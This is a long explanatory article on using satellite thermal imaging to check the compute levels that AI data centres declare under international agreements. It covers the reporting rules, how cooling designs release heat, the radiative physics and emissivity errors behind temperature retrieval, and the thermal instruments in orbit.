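# Satellite thermal sensing as a check on declared data-centre compute

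## What is declared, and why heat might check it

Satellite thermal sensing measures the temperature of the Earth's surface from orbit by detecting the infrared radiation it gives off. Scientists have long used it to study volcanoes, farmland and overheated cities. More recently, researchers who study how states could police an agreement on artificial intelligence have proposed using it on data centres, the buildings and campuses that house large numbers of networked computers. Developers train and run the largest AI models there, on specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The amount of calculation involved, usually called compute, is one of the few parts of AI development that leaves a physical trace, which is why many proposed AI rules would limit it.

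A limit on compute needs a declared figure. A site's declared compute level is what its operator or government says it contains or uses, measured in chips, computing rate or total operations. The other parties then have to decide whether to believe the figure, possibly without ever entering the site. Heat is an attractive check because computers unavoidably turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and satellites can observe a warm roof without anyone's permission.

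### What a declaration can state

An operator could declare its chips by type and number, the site's capacity, the energy the site used over a month or a year, or the number of computing operations performed. Capacity is the largest load the site's builders designed it to carry, and load is the electrical power the site draws at a given moment, in megawatts (MW). Operations are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic).

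Of the declared quantities, heat tracks energy use most closely, because nearly all the energy a site uses leaves it as heat. It is a weaker check on chip count, because a chip that is switched off gives off no heat. If an operator declares 50,000 chips and the site sheds more heat than 50,000 such chips and their cooling could produce, either the declaration is too low or something else on the site is drawing power. Less heat than expected does not show that the count is wrong, because some of the chips may be idle. Heat can likewise reveal an understated capacity, but it cannot confirm either figure.

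Most treaty proposals limit operations, the declared quantity least directly related to heat. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP for training a single model. These thresholds are also hard to check by satellite because they apply to a model rather than a building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres at once, so no single site's heat record could have been compared with the total.

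### The rules that exist

Among existing rules, the European Union's energy-reporting scheme comes closest to a declaration for each site, although it is meant to improve energy efficiency and does not concern AI. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report to a European database by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. IT power is the power used by servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses. The installed figure is the sum of the equipment's nominal ratings, so it does not show how much the equipment was used.

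Two other entries give the total energy the site consumed and the energy its IT equipment consumed. The first divided by the second is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site that reports 438 gigawatt-hours in total and 365 for its IT equipment has a PUE of 1.2. Dividing the total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of 50 MW, but this doesn't show how the load varied. A site that ran at 100 MW for half the year and drew no power for the other half would report the same total.

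The return also includes a capacity rating for the servers, but this is a benchmark score for what they could do, and operators may estimate it from tables of processor part numbers. The return does not give the number of AI accelerators or the number of operations performed. A thermal analyst would be more interested in the water the site takes in, the heat it passes on to outside users, and the average temperature of the fluid that carries heat out of the computer rooms. All three bear on how much of the site's heat ends up where a satellite might detect it.

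Outsiders cannot see any of this information for a particular site. The European Commission and the member states can see individual returns but must keep them confidential, and the public gets totals and averages by country and for the Union. The Commission published an analysis of the first round of returns in July 2025 and runs an online dashboard of the aggregated figures. In that round, operators who could not gather their energy figures for technical reasons could leave them out if they explained why.

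More data may become public. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a revised draft of July 2026 that would give each site a public label, graded A to G for PUE and for water use, with the first labels due by August 2027. When the law firm wrote, the draft still needed approval from the member states and the European Parliament. A published PUE grade would give an outside analyst some help in estimating a site's IT power from its load. However, the draft exempts data centres that support defence and civil protection, which are presumably the ones a rival state would most like to check, and it defers the question of auditing the reported data to a review due by the end of 2028.

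Rules written for AI are based on a different figure, compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then give the authorities risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers whose training runs passed a compute threshold. It also covered cloud providers that hosted clusters with a computing rate above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. The hosting duty was close to a declared compute level for a site, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware, finds that the European, American and British arrangements share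 a weakness, because all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves and none comes with an independent technical means of checking them.

States declare even less to each other, and an international declaration that heat might check is hypothetical for now. Press coverage cannot rule out an unpublished arrangement, but the agreements reported in autumn 2026 are about other things. In September the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement left open what information each side would pass on. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the notification mechanism was not yet working in mid-November. The accord in that headline concerns the theft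 and smuggling of sensitive technology and the protection of critical infrastructure. Later that month the American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

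### From computation to a satellite signal

Computation uses electricity, which becomes heat. The heat warms surfaces, which emit infrared radiation that a satellite can record. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s, an older Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 MW, counting only the IT equipment at its full rated power. With a PUE of 1.2, the whole site would draw 156 MW. All of that power must then leave the site as heat, except for what the building and its cooling water store for a while.

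The arithmetic so far is fairly reliable, but the link between heat output and surface temperature is much less certain, because most of the heat leaves in moving air or evaporating water and only some of it warms the roof, the cooling equipment and the ground nearby. Satellites measure the infrared radiation these surfaces emit. Analysts use it to infer land surface temperature (LST), the temperature of the ground, roofs and equipment, which can differ a good deal from that of the air above. Because sunshine also warms these surfaces, the relevant quantity for the load is the temperature excess, meaning how much warmer a surface is than it would be if the site were idle. Nobody can observe this excess directly, so an analyst has to estimate the idle temperature or work from a baseline, which is a record of the site at a known load.

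The last link, from surface to sensor, adds further difficulties. Satellites measure heat in the longwave infrared (about 8 to 14 micrometres) and the midwave infrared (about 3 to 5 micrometres). Real surfaces emit only a fraction of what a perfect emitter would at the same temperature. This fraction, called emissivity, depends on the material. Bare metal has a low emissivity, so it can look much colder than it is. Many thermal images are also coarse, so one pixel may average a hot row of fans with a cool car park. The temperature measured for this mixed pixel is not the temperature of either surface.

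Inferring the computation from the image requires working backwards through each step that connects them, and every step adds error.

### Four questions

How much of that error is tolerable depends on which of four questions one is asking about a suspected or declared data centre: whether it exists, whether it is running or idle, how much power it draws, or how much computation it does.

These questions need to stay separate because different false declarations take different measurements to catch. Suppose an operator declares a load of 40 MW but runs the site at 80 MW. The site exists and is running, as declared, so even perfect answers to the first two questions would not reveal the discrepancy. Only a measurement of load could, and it would have to be accurate enough to distinguish 80 MW from 40 MW in whatever weather the site had. If the operator instead declares that the site has shut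 down, the second question is enough, and a crude instrument might do.

Estimating computation takes a further step, because the same 80 MW supports very different numbers of operations depending on the chips and how busy they are. Errors also matter less for the first question than for the third. If an infrared search for hidden sites turns up a few steelworks, someone can rule them out by looking at a photograph, whereas an error in the temperature of a known site directly affects the estimate of its load.

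### What verification researchers expect of infrared

In arms control, instruments of this sort are called national technical means. They are a state's own remote instruments, such as satellites, which it uses to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and when agreements did come in the early 1970s, the parties verified them with satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. In the treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's technical means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text for the United States and China, adopts that wording. The precedent is limited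 because the missile treaties capped things that an analyst can count in a photograph, such as launchers, and a load in megawatts can't be counted that way.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, made the early case for using infrared in the AI setting. They call it "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres because computing hardware produces heat signatures that are hard to mask. They argue this without giving temperatures, a minimum site size or an error rate, and they name two obvious ways to evade detection, building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. They propose infrared only for detecting whether a data centre exists. To learn how much computing it does, they turn to energy monitoring, and expect even that to catch only large violations.

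Scher and Thiergart suggest that thermal imaging could detect data centres in use, since a site that computes and cools around the clock may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. They rate the feasibility as high and the time needed as under a year. They also mention thermal imaging, more tentatively, as one way to confirm that an operator has unplugged a site. Both uses address the second question. The high rating deserves some caution because the only earlier work they list for it is the paper by Wasil and colleagues. Ansari cites the same paper for his claim that infrared can reveal undeclared data centres. Much of the agreement in this literature therefore goes back to one short passage, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears.

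Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less enthusiastic about the idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review. They divide verification into checking a state's declared uses of compute and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. They split the second task into accounting for known data centres and finding hidden ones. Infrared images appear only under the search for hidden sites, as one of fifteen supplementary mechanisms, all of which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention. They still see some value in a check that a state can evade. For example, a state that puts a data centre under water to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few firms that know how to build one, and people at that firm could reveal the project.

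Scher and Thiergart have a different reason to doubt any method that starts from buildings. Developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. Twenty such clusters would hold the same 100,000 chips as the example above but spread the heat across twenty ordinary-looking sites. Thermal sensing that works on a 150 MW campus may therefore be useless against the sites that a determined violator would choose. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory onwards, though they think agreements would benefit from monitoring data centres too.

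Ansari rates power monitoring, in which he includes infrared, as deployable today for coarse detection. He adds that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training runs from power use.

All four papers propose measuring the load of a known site by means other than satellites. Wasil and colleagues would use grid data, which they expect a state might have to obtain by espionage, or devices that measure activity on the grid. Scher and Thiergart would compare a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its chips, and they list this under physical inspections. Baker and colleagues would put sensors inside the data centre, and Ansari points to the metering that facilities already have. Each of these methods requires the operator's cooperation or access to somebody's records, so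 a thermal estimate of load would be useful mainly where a verifier has neither.

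## How heat leaves a data centre

A data centre's cooling system takes heat from the chips and releases it outdoors. The cooling method determines how much of that heat warms surfaces that a satellite can measure, so two sites with the same load can look different from orbit. One may have rows of warm fan units on its roof, while the other pumps its heat into a river and has a roof no warmer than a warehouse's.

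### From the chip to the outdoor equipment

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of data-centre cooling, describes three loops that usually carry heat out of a site. The first collects heat from the servers with air or a liquid. It passes the heat to a second loop, often of chilled water, and a third carries it to the equipment outside. Some newer AI sites need only two loops because their chips tolerate a warmer coolant.

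Air or liquid can carry heat away from the servers, but in most designs both release it through outdoor fans or towers, which are the parts a satellite can observe. In AI servers, the liquid typically enters at about 50 °C and leaves at about 60 °C. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal*, assume that the liquid can collect 89% of the heat from a server with eight AI chips but only 46% from a server with none, with air removing the rest.

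### The energy balance and a worked example

For a site that burns no fuel of its own, energy in equals energy out plus whatever the site stores:

load + absorbed sunlight = heat in moving air + heat in water vapour + heat in exported water + net infrared radiation + change in stored heat

A thermal satellite responds to only one of these terms, the infrared radiation, so the question is how large that term is.

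A surface radiates εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where ε is its emissivity, T its temperature in kelvin and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. Differentiating with respect to temperature gives the extra radiation per degree, 4εσT³. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.95, this comes to about 5.8 W/m² for each kelvin of warming. (A difference of one kelvin is the same as a difference of 1 °C.)

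Now take an imaginary site with the following properties. All of them are assumptions, chosen mainly for round numbers.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Load | 100 MW |
| Area of the whole site | 200,000 m² |
| Area of warm cooling equipment, seen from above | 20,000 m² |
| Temperature excess of that equipment | 10 K |
| Warming of the air that passes through it | 10 K |
| Emissivity and starting temperature | 0.95 and 300 K |

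The equipment radiates an extra 5.8 × 10 × 20,000 watts, or about 1.2 MW, which is roughly 1% of the heat the site has to get rid of. Nearly all the rest goes into moving air. Warming one kilogram of air by one kelvin takes about 1,000 joules, so removing 100 MW with air that warms by 10 K takes about 10 tonnes of air every second, or some 8,500 cubic metres.

The imaginary 100 MW site is large, though well short of the largest AI campuses. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) found an average capacity of 39.9 MW across 403 of the largest American sites, and about 1,600 watts of capacity per square metre of floor. At that density, 100 MW needs 62,500 m² of floor, which fits comfortably on the assumed plot. Measurements also give some support to the assumed 10 K rise in air temperature. *Turning down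 the heat from data centers* (Arizona State University, 2026) reports that banks of air-cooled condensers at sites around Phoenix blew out air 8 to 14 K warmer than the surrounding air.

The area of the warm equipment and its temperature excess are less certain, since both vary with the design, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the excess were 20 K instead of 10 K, the extra radiation would still be only about 2.5 MW. The excess is also local, so its average over the whole plot is only 1 K, which is the relevant figure if a single pixel covers the site.

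Midday sun can deliver about 1,000 W/m², or 200 MW over the whole plot. If the ground and roofs absorb half of it, they take in as much heat as the servers produce. The sun also heats these surfaces directly, whereas the cooling system is designed to carry the servers' heat away. During the day, a small change in a roof's reflectivity can easily outweigh the effect of the server load.

The climate model in *Spatially concentrated heat emissions from data centers lead to localized urban warming* (Hu, Shehabi and colleagues) adds data-centre heat to the air between buildings, and surfaces warm only as a result. A study of twelve data centres near Tokyo is consistent with this. It found negligible warming directly over the sites at night, according to the publisher's account, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026).

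### Air-cooled units and dry coolers

The imaginary site resembles one with air-cooled chillers, refrigeration machines with their own fans that usually sit on the roof or beside the building. A compressor raises the temperature of a refrigerant, which then flows through a coil of finned tubes while the fans pull outside air across the coil. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres using satellite images and documents, identified air-cooled chillers at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by their rectangular shape and the 24 fans on each unit.

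Air-cooled systems evaporate no water, so almost all the heat leaves as warm air, including heat from the electricity the compressors use. The coils, fan housings, metal casings and any part of the roof that the exhaust blows across also warm up. A thermal camera barely detects the warm air itself. Satellites measure in the longwave infrared because clear air absorbs little of that radiation, which also means that air emits little of it.

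The warm air also disperses quickly. The Arizona researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four sites of 36 to 169 MW. Air downwind was on average only 0.7 to 0.9 K warmer than air upwind, with a maximum difference of about 2 K, and they could detect the difference up to about 500 metres away. The ground under the plume would normally warm by less than the air.

A dry cooler has the coil and fans of a chiller but no refrigeration, so it can cool the liquid only to a few degrees above the outside air temperature. Masanet uses 5 °C as a rule of thumb. If the chips accept liquid at 45 °C, a dry cooler can cool it enough until the outside air reaches 40 °C, so chillers are unnecessary in most places for most of the year.

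Warm liquid should make these coolers easier to detect in winter. Liquid that returns from the servers at 60 °C may keep the coils 50 K warmer than the air on a cold night. That contrast would shrink in summer even if the load stayed the same, so an analyst would need to interpret it carefully. The fans and grilles that cover the coils also affect how much of them is visible from above.

Some sites use outside air more directly. When the air is cool enough, fans draw it through filters, push it through the server halls and blow it out again. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026), a study of water use in data centres, gives 27 °C as a typical upper limit for the outside air. This method leaves even less for a satellite to measure, because the heat reaches the atmosphere without passing through a large outdoor coil. Epoch AI also reports that Amazon's standard data-centre buildings have no obvious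 outdoor fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Cooling towers

In an evaporative cooling tower, pumps send warm water to the top and nozzles spray it downwards while a fan draws air up through the spray. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest before it collects at the bottom. The tower may serve a chiller inside the building, in which case the chiller's hot part is out of sight. In cool or dry weather, the tower can often provide enough cooling without a chiller.

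Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. If evaporation carried away all of the imaginary site's 100 MW, it would take about 40 kilograms of water a second, or about 3,600 tonnes a day. In practice the air also leaves warmer, so evaporation carries only part of the heat. A thermal camera misses most of the heat, whether it leaves in water vapour or in warm air. Water vapour absorbs and emits somewhat more infrared than dry air, but a plume a few metres thick adds little to what the camera detects. If the vapour condenses into a visible cloud, the camera records the temperature of the droplets, and the cloud may hide the equipment underneath.

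The tower does not have to be warm. Evaporation can cool water towards the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature a wet surface reaches in the surrounding air. In dry weather, this is far below the ordinary air temperature. *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026) models a system whose towers nominally deliver water 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature. On a hot, dry afternoon, such a tower could be cooler than everything else on the roof.

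Towers are also compact. A building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI estimates from the fans that the seven towers can together remove about 210 MW of heat. The fourteen fan openings cover only about 330 m². If they were 10 K warmer than when idle, they would radiate about 20 kW more, or about 0.01% of the heat passing through. This leaves out the towers' casings, but even a generous allowance for those would not bring the figure near the 1% in the air-cooled example.

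Cooling designs are easy to confuse. Epoch AI first mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and so estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Hybrid designs combine features of cooling towers and dry coolers. In a closed-circuit tower, the liquid stays inside pipes while a separate spray wets their outside. Some dry coolers have an adiabatic assist, which adds water to the incoming air on hot days to cool it before it reaches the coil. Such a unit behaves like a dry cooler for most of the year and more like a tower in a heatwave.

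### Rivers, seas and heat networks

A site can also dispose of its heat in water that it doesn't evaporate. In once-through cooling, pumps take water from a river, a lake or the sea, pass it through a heat exchanger and return it warmer. A flow of 2.4 tonnes a second, warmed by 10 K, would carry the whole 100 MW. The only warm surface may be a patch of water at the outfall, which currents mix and carry away, and if the outfall is deep, even that patch may not appear. An underwater data centre has no outdoor cooling equipment to observe.

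A heat network pipes the waste heat to homes or other buildings. Fang and colleagues cite particular schemes in which data centres cover up to 80% of local heating demand, but they note that the heat does not travel far and that demand for it is highly seasonal. A site that serves a network therefore needs another outlet for its heat in summer. To a satellite, its coolers would seem to start up in spring and shut down in autumn, even though the computing load stayed the same. An analyst who did not know about the heat network could conclude that the site computes mainly in summer.

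### Why the temperature need not follow the load

Even at a site whose design is known, the temperature excess may not be proportional to the load, because it also depends on fan speed. Suppose the load of the imaginary site drops from 100 MW to 50 MW. If the fans keep their speed, the same 10 tonnes of air a second carries half the heat and warms by 5 K instead of 10 K. If they slow to half speed, only 5 tonnes of air a second passes through the site, and it still warms by 10 K.

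Operators can save a lot of power by slowing the fans. Airflow is roughly proportional to fan speed, an approximation also used in *Integrated Thermal and Power Management for Wave-Powered Subsea Data Centers* (2026), but the power a fan needs rises with about the cube of its speed. A fan at half speed therefore needs roughly an eighth of the power. In the cooling model of *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026), the controller varies the speed of the tower fans to hold the outgoing water at a set temperature. An analyst would like to see that temperature change with load, but this kind of control keeps it steady, so the equipment looks much the same from above at high and low load. The amount of warm air does change, but the camera barely registers it.

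*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) examines a liquid-cooled system in which tower fans used 73% of the cooling energy. It calculates that letting the supply water run 2.7 °C warmer on average would cut the fans' share by 17.9%. The towers at such a site would probably look warmer after the change, even though the servers were doing the same work and the total load had fallen slightly.

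Many plants also switch their cooling on in stages. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) describes one such controller. Below a lower temperature limit the cooling is off, above an upper limit it runs at full capacity, and in between the controller rounds up to the next stage. With four stages, the plant can run at 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its cooling capacity. If the heat load requires 60%, the plant has to alternate between 50 and 75%, so two images taken an hour apart could show different numbers of warm units even though the load is constant. In a sharp image, each added stage appears as more warm units, each about as warm as the ones already running. The warm area would then be the useful measure, although it also changes in steps.

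A plant with more heat to remove doesn't always run more fans. *Co-optimize condenser water temperature and cooling tower fan using high-fidelity synthetic data* (2025) includes an operating schedule for a plant with two chillers. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 7 °C, the schedule runs eight tower fans for a cooling load of 200 tons (about 0.7 MW) and four for 800 tons. The schedule comes from an optimisation exercise, and other plants will differ, but an analyst who counted running fans at this plant would rank the two loads in the wrong order.

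A dry cooler cannot deliver water at 32 °C in the summer air of Tampa, Florida (*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, 2026), so a site there also needs a chiller or evaporative cooling. Running chillers warms more equipment and adds heat from the compressors, whereas running sprays cools the wet surfaces, possibly when the site is rejecting the most heat. A rise in outdoor temperature can therefore raise or lower the apparent excess, depending on which equipment the operator installed.

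Controllers also adjust to humidity. *LC-Opt* (2025), a test environment for cooling controls, includes a rule that changes the target temperature for water leaving the tower according to the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. Under such a rule, tower temperatures can differ between two days with the same load and air temperature because one was more humid.

Finally, heat may leave a data centre hours after the servers produce it. Some sites have tanks of water that they can chill at night and use for cooling in the afternoon, which reduces their peak demand for power. The chillers' outdoor units would then be warmest at night, so an image taken in the afternoon would understate the servers' activity and one taken at night would overstate it.

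### How PUE varies with the weather

The weather also changes the load. PUE, the ratio of total to IT energy, is above 1 mainly because of cooling. It falls on cold nights, when outside air or a dry cooler is enough and the compressors are off, and rises on hot afternoons.

Published PUE values are usually yearly averages. Epoch AI cites 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW and above. To estimate a site's peak power needs, it assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. It expects peak values to be slightly above the average because of hot summer days. In simulations of 19 American climate zones in Masanet's review, PUE depends heavily on the cooling design and on how much of the year the site can run without its chillers. The review's simulations of a site in El Paso, Texas, show PUE varying by the hour and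 by the month. Designs that save water have historically had a higher PUE, although chips that can be cooled with warm liquid may remove much of that difference.

If the imaginary site has a PUE of 1.2 at its stated load of 100 MW, its IT power is 83 MW. If the PUE fell to 1.1 on a cool night and rose to 1.3 on a hot day, the load would move between 92 and 108 MW with no change in the computing. An analyst who measured the load perfectly but ignored the weather could mistake this swing for a change in computing. The PUE values of 1.1 and 1.3 are illustrative, and the swing at a very efficient site would be much smaller.

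Hu and colleagues estimate that California's data centres together gave off a nearly constant 5.5 to 5.7 gigawatts of heat throughout July 2023. This is limited evidence that heat from a single monitored site would be as steady, because the estimate covers only one summer month and adding many sites together smooths out the variation at each of them.

### Transformers and generators

Transformers also give off heat, because they lose a little energy as they step the grid's high voltage down to what the site can use. If the loss is 0.5% (an assumption), the transformers at the imaginary site give off 0.5 MW. They might be a cleaner sign of load than the cooling equipment, because they stand apart from it, often in an open yard, and don't switch to evaporation in summer. But their heat is not proportional to the load. Part of the loss is present whenever the transformer has voltage. The rest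 grows with the square of the current, so that part falls to a quarter when the load halves. Large transformers may also have their own staged fans. Transformers are small targets too, and in some countries, including China, the substation is often inside a building.

Backup generators are usually diesel engines in rows along the building. They are cold most of the time and run during tests or power cuts, or when the operator wants to draw less from the grid. A warm row of generators in a single image is therefore weak evidence of how heavily the servers are being used.

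Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, notes that generating power on site adds to the heat a data centre gives off, and that this extra heat can exceed the heat from the servers. If gas turbines that turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity supplied the imaginary site's everyday power, they would burn 250 MW of gas to produce its 100 MW. The other 150 MW would leave mainly in the exhaust, which is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air from a cooling unit. An analyst who counted the turbines' heat as part of the load could put the load at two and a half times its true value, even with a perfect measurement of the site's total heat.

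## What thermal satellites measure

A satellite's detector records radiance, the power that arrives from a particular direction per unit of area and wavelength. An analyst must convert this into the temperature of a surface several hundred kilometres below, which requires knowing how the air altered the radiation on its way up and how well the surface emits. Each of these usually causes more error than the detector.

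### From radiance to temperature

Planck's law gives the radiance L of a perfect emitter at wavelength λ and temperature T:

L(λ, T) = c₁ / (λ⁵ [exp(c₂/λT) − 1])

With λ in micrometres (µm) and T in kelvin, c₁ is 1.191 × 10⁸, c₂ is 14,388, and L is in watts per square metre per steradian (the unit of solid angle) per micrometre. The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 have their main thermal band at 10.8 µm. At that wavelength, a perfect emitter has a radiance of 9.67 at 300 K and 11.18 at 310 K, about 16% more. Solving the formula for T converts a measured radiance into a brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would produce that radiance.

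An analyst still has to correct this for the surface's emissivity and for the air, which absorbs some of the radiation and adds some of its own. Arab, Mueller and colleagues, in *Enhancements to the USGS Landsat Level 2 surface temperature and emissivity product*, describe how the US Geological Survey (USGS) allows for this in its standard Landsat temperature product. The starting point is the equation

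L_obs = τ [ε L_T + (1 − ε) L↓] + L↑

A surface with emissivity ε emits radiance ε L_T, where L_T is the radiance of a perfect emitter at the same temperature. It also reflects a fraction 1 − ε of the sky's radiance, L↓. The air transmits a fraction τ of the total and adds its own radiance, L↑, giving L_obs, the radiance at the satellite.

Suppose τ is 0.85, L↑ is 1.2 and L↓ is 2.0, plausible values for fairly dry air. A surface at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.95 then sends up 9.29 units of radiance, of which 7.89 reach the satellite. The air adds 1.2, so the satellite records 9.09, which corresponds to a brightness temperature of 296 K. The correction has to add back the missing 4 K, and usually more in humid air.

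The single-channel method solves the equation for L_T with data from one thermal band. It takes air temperature and humidity from a weather model, which gives them at 42 pressure levels every three hours, at grid points roughly 50 km apart. A second program calculates τ, L↑ and L↓ from those profiles, and the Survey interpolates the results to each pixel. A data centre and a field 5 km away therefore receive almost the same correction. If that correction is wrong, most of the error cancels when an analyst subtracts one temperature from the other.

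The split-window method uses two neighbouring bands, at 10.8 and 12.0 µm on Landsat. Water vapour absorbs more strongly in the second, so the gap between the two brightness temperatures shows how much the air has absorbed. In outline, the formula is

T_s = b₀ + B₁ (T₁ + T₂)/2 + B₂ (T₁ − T₂)/2 + b₇ (T₁ − T₂)²

where T_s is the surface temperature and T₁ and T₂ are the two brightness temperatures. Researchers fit the coefficients to simulated atmospheres, and B₁ and B₂ also depend on the surface's emissivity in each band. The method generally copes better with humid air, but it still needs somebody to supply the emissivities.

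The Survey uses the single-channel method for the whole Landsat record, partly because the older satellites had only one thermal band and partly because stray light affects the second band on Landsat 8. It may adopt the split-window method for Landsat 8 and 9 in its next reprocessing of the archive, due no earlier than December 2028. When Arab and colleagues ran both methods on the same images, the split-window temperatures were about 1.2 K cooler on average. An analyst who switched methods partway through a record could mistake that difference for a drop in a site's load.

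### What a wrong emissivity does

An unpainted metal roof at 27 °C (300 K) with a true emissivity of 0.3 would appear to be at −18 °C, an error of 45 K, if the analyst assumed an emissivity of 0.95 under the same sky as before. The roof appears colder because it emits less than a third of what a perfect emitter would, and most of the rest of its signal is reflected from the cold sky.

An error of this kind only partly cancels when the analyst looks at changes in the roof's temperature, because the wrong emissivity also makes those changes look smaller. If the roof in this example warmed by 10 K, the calculated temperature would rise by only about 5 K, and a load estimate based on the temperature excess would be too low.

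Many large roofs have a painted or plastic surface with an emissivity nearer 0.9. Near this value, each 0.01 of error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by roughly 0.6 K, so assuming 0.95 for one of these roofs gives an error of about 3 K. Bare metal is more likely on the casings and ducts of the cooling equipment, which unfortunately matter most for estimating the load.

The standard Landsat surface temperature product handles the emissivity of new buildings poorly. It takes emissivities from a global map made with an earlier instrument, ASTER. According to USGS's *Landsat Collection 2 Surface Temperature*, the map is an average for 2000–2008. Most of today's large AI sites did not exist then, so the map describes whatever was there before. USGS adjusts the map for changes in vegetation by treating each pixel as a mixture of plants and bare soil, with no category for roofs.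 If a data centre has been built on a field, the product may well assign the emissivity of soil to the building.

An older metal roof that ASTER recorded correctly may have no temperature reading, because the processing rejects any emissivity below 0.6 as unphysical for natural land and leaves the pixel blank.

Instruments with at least three suitably placed thermal bands can avoid some of these problems, because an analyst can estimate emissivity and temperature together from the same image. The result then reflects the current roof. ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station, has five such bands, but Landsat 8 and 9 each have only two.

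### Longwave and midwave infrared

The calculations so far concern the longwave infrared, where surfaces at everyday temperatures emit most strongly. They emit much less in the midwave infrared. At 4 µm, a perfect emitter at 300 K has a radiance of 0.72 W m⁻² sr⁻¹ µm⁻¹, about a thirteenth of its value at 10.8 µm. But midwave radiance rises proportionally much faster with temperature. Warming the emitter to 310 K increases its radiance by 47% at 4 µm, compared with 16% at 10.8 µm.

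Midwave cameras can also produce sharper images. The finest detail a telescope can resolve is proportional to the wavelength divided by the telescope's diameter, so the same telescope can resolve detail about 2.7 times finer at 4 µm than at 10.8 µm. This especially helps small commercial satellites, which have no room for a large mirror.

The drawback of measuring at 4 µm is reflected sunlight. The sun delivers about 9 W/m²/µm at this wavelength, before any loss in the atmosphere. Under an overhead sun, a matt roof at 300 K that reflects 10% of this light sends back a radiance of 0.29 W/m²/sr/µm, in addition to the 0.65 it emits. An analyst who treated the total as emitted heat would overestimate the roof's temperature by almost 10 K, about the same as the temperature excess assumed for the cooling equipment at the imaginary 100 MW site. At 10.8 µm, the same calculation gives an error of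 about 0.05 K.

The midwave error varies with the height of the sun and the reflectivity of the surface. Halving the sunlight roughly halves the error, and this alone can make an unchanged roof appear cooler in a winter image than in a summer one. Bare metal reflects far more than 10%, and from some angles it reflects the sun like a mirror. Daytime midwave images can still show which units are unusually hot, but night images are much safer for temperatures that an analyst wants to convert into megawatts.

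### Instruments in orbit

The main instruments that could observe a data centre in late 2026 are listed below. "On order" means the operator takes images when a customer asks for them.

| Instrument | Infrared band | Native resolution | Revisit | Local overpass hour and night coverage | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Longwave | 100 m, delivered at 30 m | 8 days with both satellites | 10:00–10:30; some night images, but no standard temperature product from them | Free |
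| ECOSTRESS | Longwave | 70 m | 3–5 days | Hour varies; day and night | Free |
| MODIS, on Terra and Aqua | Longwave and midwave | 1 km | Daily or better | Originally 10:30 and 13:30, now drifting; day and night | Free |
| VIIRS, on weather satellites | Longwave and midwave | 375 or 750 m | Daily or better | About 13:30 and 01:30 | Free |
| SLSTR, on Sentinel-3 | Longwave and midwave | 1 km | About daily | About 10:00 and 22:00 | Free |
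| HotSat-2, from SatVu | Midwave | 3.5 m | On order | Day and night, on order | Commercial |
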